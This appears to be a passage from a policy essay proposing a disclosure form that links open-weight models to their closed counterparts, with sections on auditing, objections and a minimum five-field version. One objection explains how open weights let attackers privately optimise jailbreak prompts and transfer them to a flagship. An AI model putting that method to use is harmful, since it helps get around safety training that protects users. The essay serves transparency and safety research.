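Only someone inside the company can check whether a grader penalised the content of a model's reasoning. An auditor would need to read the reward code for every post-training run, check which examples the developer selected for fine-tuning, and interview the people responsible. The auditor could then mark each field on the public form as "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "not examined", without publishing the evidence.

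When METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, OpenAI showed them non-public details, including benchmarks it had run on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers were assessing OpenAI's methods and had only an hour for questions, so this was far from a full audit. But it shows that a developer can share such details with outsiders without publishing them.

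An audit can still miss things. The developer chooses which records to show, may not have kept all of them, and will often be paying the auditor. It is also easier to confirm that the reward code contains no reference to the chain of thought than to confirm that nothing else put indirect pressure on it.

### Objections

Post-training methods are trade secrets, among the most valuable an AI company has, and they are hard to protect once a competitor knows what to try. One answer of "same" or "different" reveals little, but a rival could combine the answers from several forms over two years to work out which parts of a recipe the company keeps and which it replaces, even if the rival published nothing itself.

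A developer can withhold any field, but companies have already volunteered many of these facts. OpenAI disclosed that gpt-oss has nearly the same tokenizer as o4-mini, and PyTorch disclosed that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the current closed version. However, the fields that interest safety researchers often interest competitors too. If every developer withheld its answers about post-training, the form would be least informative on the subject outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about. An audit would help make the answers accurate, but researchers still couldn't use the ones that were withheld.

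A standard disclosure could help attackers. With an open model's weights, an attacker can calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to comply, and can test thousands of versions in private. If the developer announces that the flagship has the same base and safety training, the attacker knows the successful prompts will probably work on the flagship too. A list of known behavioural differences could also reveal the flagship's weak spots.

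Attackers can already find out whether an attack works on both models by sending their best prompts to the flagship, which costs very little. Defenders benefit more from disclosure because they often need to understand why the attack works on both. Disclosure still helps attackers, because each trial on a closed service gives the company a chance to notice them and close their account, and someone who knows in advance that the two models are similar needs fewer trials. Developers therefore have a good case for withholding the details of fields 8, 10 and 12 from the public, or for delaying them until they have fixed a specific weakness. Publishing only "same" or "different" carries less risk, but still some.

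Completing the form and keeping it current would take a lot of work. It has fourteen fields, gpt-oss has at least three related closed models, and flagships change every few months. A good paired evaluation may take thousands of prompts, agent tests can run for hours, and lawyers will want to review every answer. Small developers might decide it is easier not to release open models at all, which would leave researchers worse off.

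The developer already has most of the answers. OpenAI had already run its paired tests, and Google DeepMind says that Gemma and Gemini go through the same safety evaluations. Running short text prompts takes very little compute compared with training a model. A developer could also name one counterpart for each open model and update the form only when that counterpart changes. This doesn't help much with long agent tasks or tests that need expert graders, and nobody has measured how much staff time the form would take. A small company without a closed flagship wouldn't have to fill it in.

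A developer could complete the standard disclosure as a box-ticking exercise and tell readers almost nothing new. It could truthfully answer "different" or "withheld" in every field, run a paired test so easy that both models score 99%, and then advertise that it had completed the disclosure, which would make it look more open than before. This worry seems realistic because Cohere came second on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, with 22 points, even though its terms ban benchmarking.

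Some of the fields are harder to fill with empty answers. An outsider can disprove a fair-proxy statement with one experiment, and anyone can see when a form has ten fields marked "withheld". Paired tests could include prompts chosen by outsiders and replaced regularly, so that developers can't train for them. The most serious objection is probably that all of this relies on people reading the forms and caring about the answers, and that a voluntary form has no penalty for a false or useless one. The form would make evasion easier to see, but any consequences would have to come from customers, regulators or journalists.

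### A minimum version

A developer that won't complete all fourteen fields should start with these five:

- **Counterpart and version**, because every other answer is about a particular closed model. A developer can fill this in within a minute.
- **Kinship and teacher**, because it is easy for the developer to answer and almost impossible for outsiders to establish.
- **Starting weights**, because a shared pre-trained base also settles most of the questions about architecture, tokenizer and pre-training data. Experiments also provide fairly strong evidence that starting weights can affect what carries over.
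- **Pressure on the chain of thought**, because outsiders have no way to check it and monitoring research depends on it.
- **One paired evaluation**, because it measures the combined effect of all the differences, including those that nobody thought to list. It needs a stated margin and enough prompts to detect a difference of that size.

The other fields are a lower priority. Readers can already inspect the open model's architecture, and knowing the closed flagship's architecture matters mainly for exact findings about internals. Full descriptions of post-training are very useful, but developers will resist them the most. A change log is less urgent if the form includes a dated version.

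For Lark and Heron, the whole minimum disclosure could look like this:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Counterpart | Heron 2.3, version of 4 March, as served to outside developers |
| Kinship and teacher | Distilled from Heron 2.1 during fine-tuning only |
| Starting weights | Different |
| Pressure on the chain of thought | Withheld |
| Paired evaluation | 500 attached prompts, medium effort, no tools, no filters; margin of 12 points; Lark refused 81% and Heron 88% (difference of 7 points, 90% interval 3 to 11) |

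A researcher could learn from these five lines that Lark refuses somewhat less often than Heron on these prompts, that the gap is within the stated margin, and that an exact direction found in Lark probably won't work in Heron. They would also know that results on monitoring Lark's reasoning can't yet support a claim about Heron, and they would know which question to ask the developer.
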